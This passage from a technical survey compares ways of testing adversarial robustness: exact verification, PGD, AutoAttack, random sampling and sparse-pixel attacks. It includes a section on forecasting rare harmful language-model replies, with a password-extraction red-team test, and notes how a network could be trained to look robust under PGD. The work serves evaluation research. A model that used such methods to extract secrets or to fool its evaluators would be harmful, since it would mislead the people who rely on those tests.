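The running time depends mostly on how many ReLUs need a switch. Most don't, because they stay on or stay off throughout a small ball around an image. In one digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 could change state at radius 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image.

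The table shows the results for four classifiers of this design, each trained for certification at its own radius. The solver reached a definite answer for every test image. All figures are percentages, and the last column covers only images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered.

| Radius | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
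|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 43 |

At radius 0.1, PGD gives nearly the right worst-case accuracy, because few images are vulnerable. At radius 0.4, it gives a worst-case accuracy of 61% of images classified correctly, but the true figure is 51%.

Tjeng and colleagues also examined which images PGD misses when it runs once per image from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest damaging change was well below the radius, but its success rate fell sharply as that change approached the radius. When damaging images exist only near the edge of the ball, the ascent probably reaches one from only a small share of starting points. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this to make a network look robust under PGD when it isn't, by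 training it so that as many images as possible have their smallest damaging change just inside the radius.

The gap was smaller in absolute terms on some other networks. For a 400-ReLU digit classifier trained on PGD images, PGD gave an error of 9.03% at radius 0.1, and the true error was 9.74%. For a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, PGD gave 76.52% at radius 8/255, and the solver bounded the true error between 77.29% and 77.60%. But that network misclassified 72.93% of unaltered images, so PGD missed about a fifth of the additional errors that an attack could cause.

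These comparisons are skewed towards networks that are easy to verify. When Tjeng and colleagues trained the 4,804-ReLU design on PGD images instead, 546 ReLUs on average could change state, and the solver took 136 seconds per image. It ran out of time on some images, so the true error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%. In 2026, De Palma's verifier could still certify almost no images for a network trained only on attacked images. For most classifiers trained this way, the gap between PGD and the true worst case is unknown.

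### Gradients that make a model look robust

Projected ascent fails much more badly when the gradient does not lead toward higher loss, a problem called gradient masking. Damaging inputs still exist, but the search cannot find them, so the model looks robust.

A confident classifier can make the gradient vanish by accident. If there are two labels and the correct one scores 10 higher, the wrong label has a probability of about 0.00005, and the gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to that probability. If we multiply all the scores by 10, every image keeps its predicted label, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the probability falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic can barely distinguish from zero.

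Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier on which this had happened for nearly every colour value, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no label, made the same attack much more effective. Their replacement for cross-entropy, which ignores the scale of the scores, divides one difference between scores by another:

(highest wrong score − correct score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

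For scores of 10, 4 and 2, where 10 is the correct label's score, this is −6/8, or −0.75. It is still −0.75 when all three scores are multiplied by 10.

Other models lose their gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference, ICLR 2018, and found that seven relied on disturbed gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that the original papers had set. Three examples, with accuracy in per cent at an l-infinity radius of 0.031, are:

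| Defence | Lowest accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| PixelDefend | 46 | 9 |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0 |

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves all ten digits unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the model as usual to compute the loss, but replaced each jump with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. The resulting direction is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Under this attack, the defended model's accuracy was below the 47% they measured for PGD training without the encoding.

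PixelDefend cleans up each image with a long calculation before classifying it, and its designers had dismissed an attack through the whole calculation as too difficult. Athalye and colleagues again substituted an approximation for the calculation in the backward pass. Another defence resizes the image randomly each time, so the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the gradient for the next. They attacked it by following the average gradient over many draws.

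Both defences that survived trained models on attacked images, and one was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The exact comparison above suggests that their survival is only partly reassuring, since PGD can miss vulnerable images even when nothing disturbs the gradient.

According to Athalye and colleagues, an evaluator should be suspicious if a larger radius makes an attack less successful, or if an attack with no limit on the change ever fails to fool the classifier. It is also suspicious if an attack with many steps does no better than one with a single step, or if an attack without access to the gradient, or random sampling within the ball, does better than an attack that uses the gradient. The thermometer results already contained one of these signs. Images that the defense's designers had made to fool a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while their gradient attack on the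 defended model itself lowered it only to 80%. A model that shows none of these signs may still have misleading gradients.

### What the attack's loss curve reveals

An evaluator might also look at the path of the attack as well as its result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps on three versions of a small network that recognises items of clothing. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had trained on PGD images, with radii of 0.1 and 0.2. Their accuracy under PGD with three restarts, in per cent, was:

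| Training | Attack radius 0.1 | Attack radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, radius 0.1 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| PGD, radius 0.2 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

The two PGD-trained versions had similar average loss curves, with final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably reveal robustness, because the two versions differ in accuracy by 60 percentage points at radius 0.2. But the curves come from attacks with radius 0.1, where the versions differ by only about 2 points, so one would expect similar curves. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a loss curve at one radius can't predict robustness at a larger one, and neither can accuracy at radius 0.1.

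The average cosine between gradients at successive early steps was 0.76 in the version trained at radius 0.1 and 0.20 in the version trained at 0.2 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A steady gradient direction is therefore not necessary for robustness, at least on this one network and data set.

Durgule also takes the curves' flattening before step 20 as a sign that the attack had nearly converged, but a curve flattens at any stationary point, even one far below the maximum.

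### AutoAttack and the published figures

Athalye and colleagues adapted each attack by hand to the defence it targeted. AutoAttack is a fixed test for use when nobody adapts the attacks by hand. It combines four attacks: APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with the ratio loss aimed at each of nine wrong labels, a gradient attack called FAB that looks for the smallest damaging change, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

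An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, because attacks can fail on different images. If one attack fools half the images and another fools the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but the true worst-case accuracy is zero.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 classifiers. Many of the original papers had relied on PGD or a weaker attack, and some had tried to follow published guidelines for careful evaluation. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

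RobustBench ranks its models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it also lists the best known accuracy for each model, so a stronger attack can correct the AutoAttack figure. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models on RobustBench across four combinations of data set and radius. The most popular combination, CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity radius of 8/255, had 98 models, the newest from 2024. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%, compared with 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD for the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017.

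The best model's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.6%, about 6 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Its 75.28% accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its accuracy in the true worst case. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

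## What can random sampling find, and what can it guarantee?

Random sampling draws points independently from the uncertainty set, computes the loss at each and keeps the highest. It needs no gradient, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. In a set with thousands of dimensions, the highest loss it finds is usually far below the worst-case loss. But the draws show how common high losses are in the set, which gradient ascent doesn't measure.

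### One gradient step against a million draws

Gradient search and random sampling can be compared exactly for a linear loss on the surface of an l2 ball of radius ε. One step of length ε along the gradient achieves the maximum increase in loss. A random step of the same length increases the loss by t times that maximum, where t is the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. The best of N random steps therefore achieves a share of the maximum equal to the largest of their N values of t.

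If we point the first axis along the gradient, t is the first coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1. In three dimensions, every value of t between −1 and 1 is equally likely, because slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area. The largest of N such values is on average

(N − 1) / (N + 1)

which reaches 0.99 at N = 199.

In n dimensions, the squares of the coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so t² averages 1/n. For a small colour photograph, with n = 3,072, a typical t is about 1/√3072, or 0.018. When n is large, t closely follows a bell curve. The largest of a million draws from a bell curve is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest t in a million samples averages about 4.86 × 0.018, or 0.09.

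| Draws | Average share of the maximum, 3 dimensions | Average share, 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99% | 5.0% |
| 1 million | 99.9998% | 8.8% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9999% | 11% |

Increasing the number of draws, N, helps very little, because the largest value found grows only with the square root of ln N. A reasonable chance of reaching half the maximum would require about 10¹⁹⁴ draws.

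Random sampling does no better in the l-infinity ball if all the slopes have the same size. A random corner of the ball changes every colour value by ε up or down, and its share of the maximum is the average of 3,072 random signs. The best of a million corners again reaches about 9% of the maximum. Drawing each change uniformly between −ε and ε reaches only about 5%.

Random sampling can take millions of draws even in ten dimensions. Polyak and Shcherbakov (2016), in *Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?*, derived the exact number of draws needed for a linear function when the points come from the whole l2 ball. In ten dimensions, a 95% chance of coming within 5% of the maximum requires 8.9 million draws. Drawing only from the surface, where the maximum lies, reduces this to about 790,000.

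All these figures assume independent draws. A random search that starts each proposal from the best point so far can accumulate many small gains.

### A guarantee that holds in any dimension

Sampling does much better if the aim is to find a loss that few other draws would exceed. Choose a small share η, and call a draw "high" if its loss is among the highest η of all possible draws. If at least one of the N draws is high, then a further draw beats the best one found with probability at most η. The chance that none of them is high is (1 − η)ᴺ. To keep this chance at or below δ, we need

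N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η))

For η = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives 688 draws. With 99.9% confidence, at most 1% of further draws would have a higher loss than any of the 688.

Tempo, Bai and Dabbene published this bound in 1997 in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, for control systems with uncertain parameters. Khargonekar and Tikku derived it independently, according to *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, by Bai, Tempo and Fu. Directly estimating the probability that a draw's loss exceeds a given level takes many more draws. Their formula requires about 38,000 to get within one percentage point with the same confidence.

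The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions because it limits only the probability of a worse draw, not how much worse that draw can be. In the linear example, the highest 1% of draws begin at 98% of the maximum in three dimensions but at 4.2% in 3,072 dimensions, so the same 688 draws guarantee far less of the maximum in 3,072 dimensions.

An example from Bai, Tempo and Fu shows how random sampling can miss a known failure. Their control system has four uncertain parameters and is stable as long as a certain number stays below zero. Calculation shows that this number is not below zero when the first parameter equals 0.01. They drew 4,603 random settings from a large box that includes this value, and the highest result was −0.000004, so every draw was stable. They concluded, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.1% of the box is unstable. This is consistent with the known failure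 because the settings with a first parameter of exactly 0.01 form a slice with no volume.

Bai, Tempo and Fu also explain how sampling can come close to the maximum itself. If the loss can't change faster than a certain rate, one draw in a small box around the worst point is enough. But the box's share of the set shrinks exponentially with the dimension. If the box is a tenth as wide as the set, a draw has a one in ten chance of landing in it in one dimension, and a one in ten billion chance in ten dimensions.

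### Probabilistic robustness

For a classifier, the natural use of such draws is to measure how often a random change flips the label. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed this failure probability as a measure of robustness, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses their definition. Probabilistic robustness is the opposite probability:

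probabilistic robustness at x = probability that x + δ gets the correct label, when δ is a random change

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can accept some risk. A network that recognises objects in front of a car will never be perfectly robust, so its maker needs to know how often it fails. A very rare failure matters little if changes to the input arise by chance.

The results of random sampling depend on the distribution of the random changes. Bai, Tempo and Fu note that the failure probability is 0 if the distribution avoids every bad point and 1 if it draws only bad points. They conclude that this probability is meaningless unless the choice of distribution is justified.

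The success rate of random sampling can also differ widely between two ordinary distributions. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of equal size, and the label flips when the correct label's score falls by 5% of the largest drop possible within the l-infinity ball. A single sign step always flips the label. If each change is +ε or −ε at random, about one draw in 360 flips it. If each change is uniform between −ε and ε, only about one in 1.3 million does.

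Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, take the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of distributions instead of choosing one distribution. If the set contains every distribution on the ball, the most damaging one puts all its probability on a single damaging point, and the measure becomes ordinary worst-case robustness. In practice, they search among mixtures of Gaussians, and a small neural network learns the means and spreads by gradient steps. Like an attack, this search can overestimate robustness.

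### Estimating very rare failures

If one change in a billion causes a failure, plain sampling needs billions of draws to estimate the failure rate. Webb and colleagues used multi-level splitting, a method from 1951, to break the rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method needs a measure of how close the classifier is to an error, such as the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. An error occurs when this difference reaches zero.

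1. Draw 10,000 random changes and find the margin that the top 10% exceed.
2. Discard the rest, and copy the surviving changes at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy many times by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the margin below the current level. This spreads the copies out over the region above that level.
4. Find the new top 10% and repeat until the level reaches zero.

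Each round multiplies the probability by 0.1, so estimating a failure rate of one in a billion takes nine rounds. With 1,000 moves per copy in each round, that is about 90 million evaluations of the network. Plain sampling would need about 10 billion draws to see ten such failures.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. A formal verifier had already checked 500 cases and shown that an error was possible in 172 of them. Splitting found an error in all 172, usually in about three seconds. Plain sampling took about three minutes to make 10 billion draws and missed the errors in the eight cases where they were rarest. Neither method reported an error in the other 328 cases, where none existed.

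The network had only six inputs, but the method also ran on photographs and on a network with about two million parameters. The two estimates agreed closely where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. The method needed more moves per copy for photographs than for handwritten digits, and more for rarer failures than for common ones.

When no error is possible, the level never reaches zero, so the method needs a stopping threshold. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues stopped when the estimated probability fell below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and counted the image as robust. Errors rarer than this can still be easy to find with a gradient. In the linear example on the l2 sphere, an error that requires half the maximum rise has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁴, so the method would report zero, but one gradient step finds it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method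 may miss such errors and may not suit cases with an effective adversary.

### Training against most changes

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trained classifiers to withstand most changes to an image instead of all of them. They replaced the worst-case loss with the loss that only a chosen share ρ of random changes exceed, such as 1%. That loss is hard to minimise directly, so they minimised an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst share ρ of changes, which they estimated from random draws around each image.

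They count an image as robust at tolerance ρ if at least 1 − ρ of random changes leave it correctly classified. On CIFAR-10, with changes drawn uniformly from the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Training | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Robust at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

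The new method did best on random changes and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images, but PGD fooled the classifier on more than 99% of images. Damaging changes therefore exist for most images but make up less than 1% of the ball.

Robey and colleagues also prove that tolerating some failures can reduce the accuracy lost to robustness. Their example is a simple problem with two Gaussian classes and an l2 ball, where the classifier must be robust to all but a share ρ of changes. As the number of dimensions n grows, the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any fixed ρ above zero, but it does not shrink if ρ is zero. The reason is the same as in the linear example. In 3,072 dimensions, 99% of random changes move the image less than 4.2% of the radius in the direction that matters, so a classifier allowed to fail on 1% of changes has to withstand only that much. This requirement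 is weak against an attacker who follows the gradient, because the attacker can move the image the full radius in that direction.

### PRBench: does PGD training already do the job?

Training on worst-case images also makes random changes less harmful. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 229 models, covering seven image data sets, ten network designs and 13 training methods. It measured accuracy on unaltered images and under four attacks, robustness to random changes, training time, and the gap between training and test images.

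These are some of their results for one network design on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The tolerance column, like their other measures of probabilistic robustness, covers only images that the model classifies correctly when unaltered. The last column is the tolerance figure multiplied by the accuracy on unaltered images, which approximates the share of all images.

| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Robust at 1% tolerance, radius 0.03 | Same, as a share of all images |
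|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 89.82 | 85.2 |
| Random uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 94.90 | 89.4 |
| Method of Robey and colleagues | 89.91 | 0.0 | 92.56 | 83.2 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 98.01 | 82.2 |

*PRBench* concludes that training against attacks improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and cautiously suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The table supports this only for images the model already classifies correctly. When all images are counted, PGD training comes last at this radius, because the trained model misclassifies more of them even before any perturbation is added. Robey and colleagues counted all images, which helps explain why their results favour their own method.

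At larger radii, PGD training protects better against random changes than training on uniform noise. At a radius of 0.12, a correctly classified image has an average chance of 94.85% of staying correctly classified after a random change with PGD training, and 70.48% with uniform noise training. PGD training is still better when measured as a share of all images, at about 80% compared with 66%.

The type of noise also affects the benchmark results. At radius 0.1, the ordinary model's probabilistic robustness is 61.65% for uniform noise, 44.20% for Gaussian noise and 43.24% for Laplace noise, which has more extreme values. For the PGD-trained model, all three figures are between 94% and 97%.

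A hybrid method runs PGD several times per image and trains on the damaging example surrounded by the largest region of other damaging examples. The trained model had 86.35% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.01% under AutoAttack, and 98.24% of correctly classified images were robust at 1% tolerance. But training took 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD and 3 for random noise.

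### Extrapolating to failures that no draw has shown

A failure rate below 1% may still be too high for a system that handles millions of inputs. If a share η of inputs causes a failure, the probability of at least one failure in n random inputs is 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this formula to harmful replies. At a failure rate of one in a million, the probability of at least one failure in a million inputs is 63%. Ruling out that rate with 99.9% confidence takes about 6.9 million random draws without a failure.

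*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a small sample. Each draw is a prompt, and its risk is the probability p that the model gives a harmful reply. This probability can be informative even when no reply in the sample was harmful. The method converts p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. It then fits a straight line and extends it to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives conditions under which the highest scores follow such a line.

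For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has p = e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, and the riskiest in a thousand has p = e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. The exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the line predicts e⁻², or 14%, for the riskiest in 10,000 and e⁻¹, or 37%, for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them and compared these with the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some forecasts missed by far more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler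 method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, state the forecast's two assumptions, which are that the line stays nearly straight far beyond the sample and that the sample contains the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

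They also built a case in which the second assumption usually fails. A language model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts come from a gradient-guided search for text that extracts the password. A sample of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a set of 891 usually contains at least one, so the scores of the ordinary prompts are a poor guide to the worst one's score.

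Polyak and Shcherbakov describe a loss whose maximum cannot be predicted from random samples. On a ball of radius 100, the loss rises slowly to 0.5 towards one pole, but climbs steeply to 1 within 1 unit of the opposite pole. In 15 dimensions, a random point lands in that steep region with probability about 10⁻¹⁵, so any extrapolation from the sampled losses would predict a maximum near 0.5. Gradient ascent from a random start would almost always climb to 0.5 as well.

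Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and a large test set, and train the model so that the forecast from the sample matches the highest scores in the test set. In the password test, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2. However, the training prompts must already include the rare kinds of failure, so the method doesn't protect against a kind that nobody has thought to include.

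## When does random search beat gradient steps, and can the two be combined?

Random search beats gradient steps when a few numbers describe the whole uncertainty set, as with rotations of an image. It also does better when the gradient poorly predicts the effect of moves as large as the set requires, which is often the case when recolouring a few pixels. For attacks on a few pixels, combining the two methods gives the best results on most models. The combined search uses the gradient to choose which changes to try, and keeps a change only if it raises the true loss.

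### Rotations and translations

An angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift describe a small movement of an image. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image's size, or 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. They interpolated between pixels, so the loss has a gradient with respect to these three numbers. The permitted set is a box, so projecting onto it means clipping each number to its allowed range.

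They compared three searches. The gradient search took 200 projected steps from a random start, each 1% of the permitted range. The grid search tried 775 combinations, with 31 angles and five shifts in each direction. The third search drew ten random transformations and kept the most damaging. For classifiers with ordinary training, the accuracy in per cent was:

| Search | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
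|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31 | 92.62 | 75.96 |
| One random draw | 94.23 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Worst of ten random draws | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Grid | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

The gradient search starts from a random draw, and its 200 steps did slightly less damage than a single random draw on CIFAR-10 and only slightly more on ImageNet. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, the gradient search used the equivalent of 600 forward passes, compared with 775 for the grid and ten for the random draws.

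When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low local maxima, and large flat regions for the digits. In pixel space, Mądry and colleagues had found that searches from different starts ended at similar losses. The results probably differ because a point is a local maximum only if the loss falls in every permitted direction. With thousands of pixels, the loss usually still rises in some direction, but with only an angle and two shifts to vary, the search can easily reach a point where no direction increases it.

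The random draws did well because damaging transformations are common. For a significant share of images, at least 20% of the grid points fooled the classifier. If 20% of transformations are damaging, ten draws have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only 2% are, the chance drops to 18%, which helps explain why the grid found so many failures that ten draws missed.

The grid can still miss damaging transformations that lie between its points, but probably not many. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that a grid finds more damaging rotations and shifts than projected gradient steps do. In a subset of its experiments, a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further. Grid search is infeasible for pixels, since testing five levels for each of 3,072 colour values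 would require about 10²¹⁴⁷ combinations.

The gradient search did worst on a digit classifier that Engstrom and colleagues had trained against l-infinity attacks. The classifier kept 81.23% accuracy under the gradient search but only 1.20% under the grid search, so relying on gradient steps would have overestimated its worst-case accuracy by at least 80 percentage points. The l-infinity training had also made this classifier more vulnerable to movement than the ordinary one.

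Even a weak search can be useful for training. Engstrom and colleagues trained classifiers on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, accuracy under the grid search was 52.76%, compared with 32.90% for a classifier trained on one random transformation per image. On CIFAR-10, it was 69.17%, compared with 58.90%.

### Learned changes in lighting and contrast

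A neural network can learn from examples to turn a daytime photograph into a night-time one, which no simple formula can do. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained networks of this kind, called generators, for changes in brightness, contrast and other conditions. Each generator takes an image and a short list of numbers, usually two, that control how the image changes. The uncertainty set consists of the permitted values of those numbers.

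Robey used the generators to train classifiers in several ways. One version drew random settings and trained on those with the highest loss, while another took projected gradient steps on the settings. The classifiers then faced test images with conditions that their original training images lacked. Four of the results, as accuracy in per cent, were:

| Training and test images | Ordinary training | One random draw | Worst of ten draws | Ten gradient steps |
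|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 35.2 | 60.2 | 58.1 | 40.7 |
| House numbers, bright to dark | 33.3 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 19.3 |
| Traffic signs, low to high contrast | 67.0 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Traffic signs, dark to bright | 65.0 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 74.8 |

In the main experiments, training on the worst of ten random draws gave higher accuracy than training with ten gradient steps in nine of ten comparisons. In six of them, the gradient version did worse than ordinary training. Robey explains that gradient steps search locally around each image, while random draws cover the whole range of settings. An earlier version of this work, *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), suggests that sampling suits data with many different conditions, and that gradient search may be better for a single difficult one.

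These results measure how useful the altered images are for training, so they do not show that random draws found higher losses. One draw worked about as well as ten, possibly because the thesis's pseudocode draws settings for a whole batch of images at a time and keeps the batch with the highest total loss, rather than selecting the worst setting for each image. If the losses vary independently, choosing the worst of ten settings for each image would raise the average loss by about 1.5 standard deviations, while choosing among ten batches of 64, the size used in the experiments, raises it by only about 0.2. The gradient version starts every image from the same setting, which probably makes its images less varied. Sampling therefore seems to help mostly by making the images more varied.

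### Dense changes and Square Attack

When every pixel may change a little and the input has thousands of dimensions, independent random draws almost never raise the loss as much as gradient steps do. A random search that builds on its best point so far does much better than independent draws. Suppose the loss is linear on an l-infinity ball, all 3,072 slopes have the same size, and the search starts at a random corner. Each query reverses the change to one randomly chosen colour value, and the search keeps the reversal if the loss rises.

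After N queries, the search has on average gained this share of the maximum increase in loss:

1 − exp(−N / 3,072)

That is 63% after 3,072 queries and 96% after 10,000, whereas the best of a million independently sampled corners reaches about 9%. A single gradient step reaches 100%, so the gradient is still thousands of times more efficient on a loss like this.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the random search in AutoAttack, is of this kind. For l-infinity balls, each proposal changes a square of neighbouring pixels to the edge of the permitted range, and the squares shrink as the search proceeds. Larger proposals save queries when neighbouring pixels need changes in the same direction. If the 3,072 values in the linear example formed blocks of 16, and all the values within a block needed the same sign, the search would reach 96% after about 625 queries instead of 10,000.

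Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack could beat gradient attacks on some standard benchmarks, even though it uses only the classifier's outputs. This can happen when gradients point in unhelpful directions or when gradient ascent stops at a low local maximum. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) notes that the usual remedy for gradient masking is now to add a gradient-free attack to a set of gradient attacks.

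### A few pixels, any colour

A pixel-sparse attack may change at most k pixels, but it may give each of them any colour. Projecting onto the set of allowed images requires only a sort, but a full change of colour is too large for the linear approximation that gradient steps rely on.

Suppose the gradient with respect to one pixel's three colour values changes by at most K per unit of distance. The linear prediction of the effect of a change of length s is then wrong by at most K × s²/2. A full change can alter each colour by up to 1, so s² can be as large as 3. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that the error can therefore be as large as 1.5K. In a dense attack with a radius of 8/255, each colour changes by only about 0.03. A full change multiplies the predicted gain by about 32 compared with this small one, but multiplies the possible error by about 1,000. For the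 same reason, the linear step overshot on the earlier loss a − a² when the radius was 1, but not when it was 0.1.

The paper compares several attacks at 10,000 steps each. Sparse PGD gives every pixel a continuous score, used to decide which pixels to change, and takes projected gradient steps on the scores and the colours. It moves to each new point even if the loss has fallen. Sparse random search (Sparse-RS) swaps some of its k pixels for randomly chosen ones and gives each new pixel a random extreme colour, with red, green and blue each fully on or off. It keeps the swap only if the loss improves. The standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, combines Sparse-RS with two versions of sparse PGD and counts an image as robust only if all three attacks fail.

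For five of the classifiers, the share of images still classified correctly, in per cent, was:

| Classifier | Pixels changed | Sparse PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse PGD | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES variant of that training | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to l-infinity changes | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
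| CIFAR-10, robust to l2 changes | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet, XCiT vision transformer | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

On the first two classifiers, the two versions of sparse PGD left 75% to 84% of images correctly classified, while random search left 35% to 61%. These classifiers had been trained to resist sparse PGD, and their gradients tend to rank pixels wrongly. At the points a search visits, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings is negative, at −0.24 and −0.17. On the XCiT, sparse PGD does better than random search, which has to find 50 useful pixels among about 50,000 without the gradient's help. There, the gradient gives some help in choosing them.

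The acceptance rule matters even when the gradient contains no information. The paper illustrates this with a simple model of a 1,024-pixel image in which 50 pixels help the attack. The attack may change 20 pixels and succeeds if at least ten of them are helpful. If it moves to a new set of pixels at every step without guidance, each set has at most about a one in 70 million chance of succeeding.

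A search that keeps each helpful pixel it finds needs only about 300 steps to collect ten. If none of its 20 pixels is helpful at first, a random swap brings in a helpful one with probability 50/1,004, or about one in 20. Later successes take longer because some swaps would remove a helpful pixel, but even the tenth takes only about 45 steps on average.

### Proposing with the gradient, accepting with the loss

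The combined method in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* is called gradient-guided random search, or GRS. It starts from k random pixels with random colours and then repeats these steps:

1. It uses the gradient to predict how much each unchanged pixel would help if changed, and how much each changed pixel helps now.
2. It draws some pixels to add, favouring those with high predicted gains, and the same number to drop, favouring those that seem to help least.
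3. It gives each added pixel the extreme colour indicated by the signs of the gradient.
4. It runs the classifier on the new image and keeps the swap only if the correct label's lead over the best wrong label has shrunk.
5. If it rejects the swap, it avoids proposing the same pixels again until it accepts another swap or runs out of untried pixels.

At first the search swaps 80% of the k pixels at once, and this share halves at preset points in the run.

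A temperature T controls how closely the draws follow the gradient. The method standardises the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its standardised score. A pixel four standard deviations above the mean is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one at T = 4, and 55 times as likely at T = 1. A very high temperature gives uniform draws, as in Sparse-RS, and a very low one always picks the top pixel.

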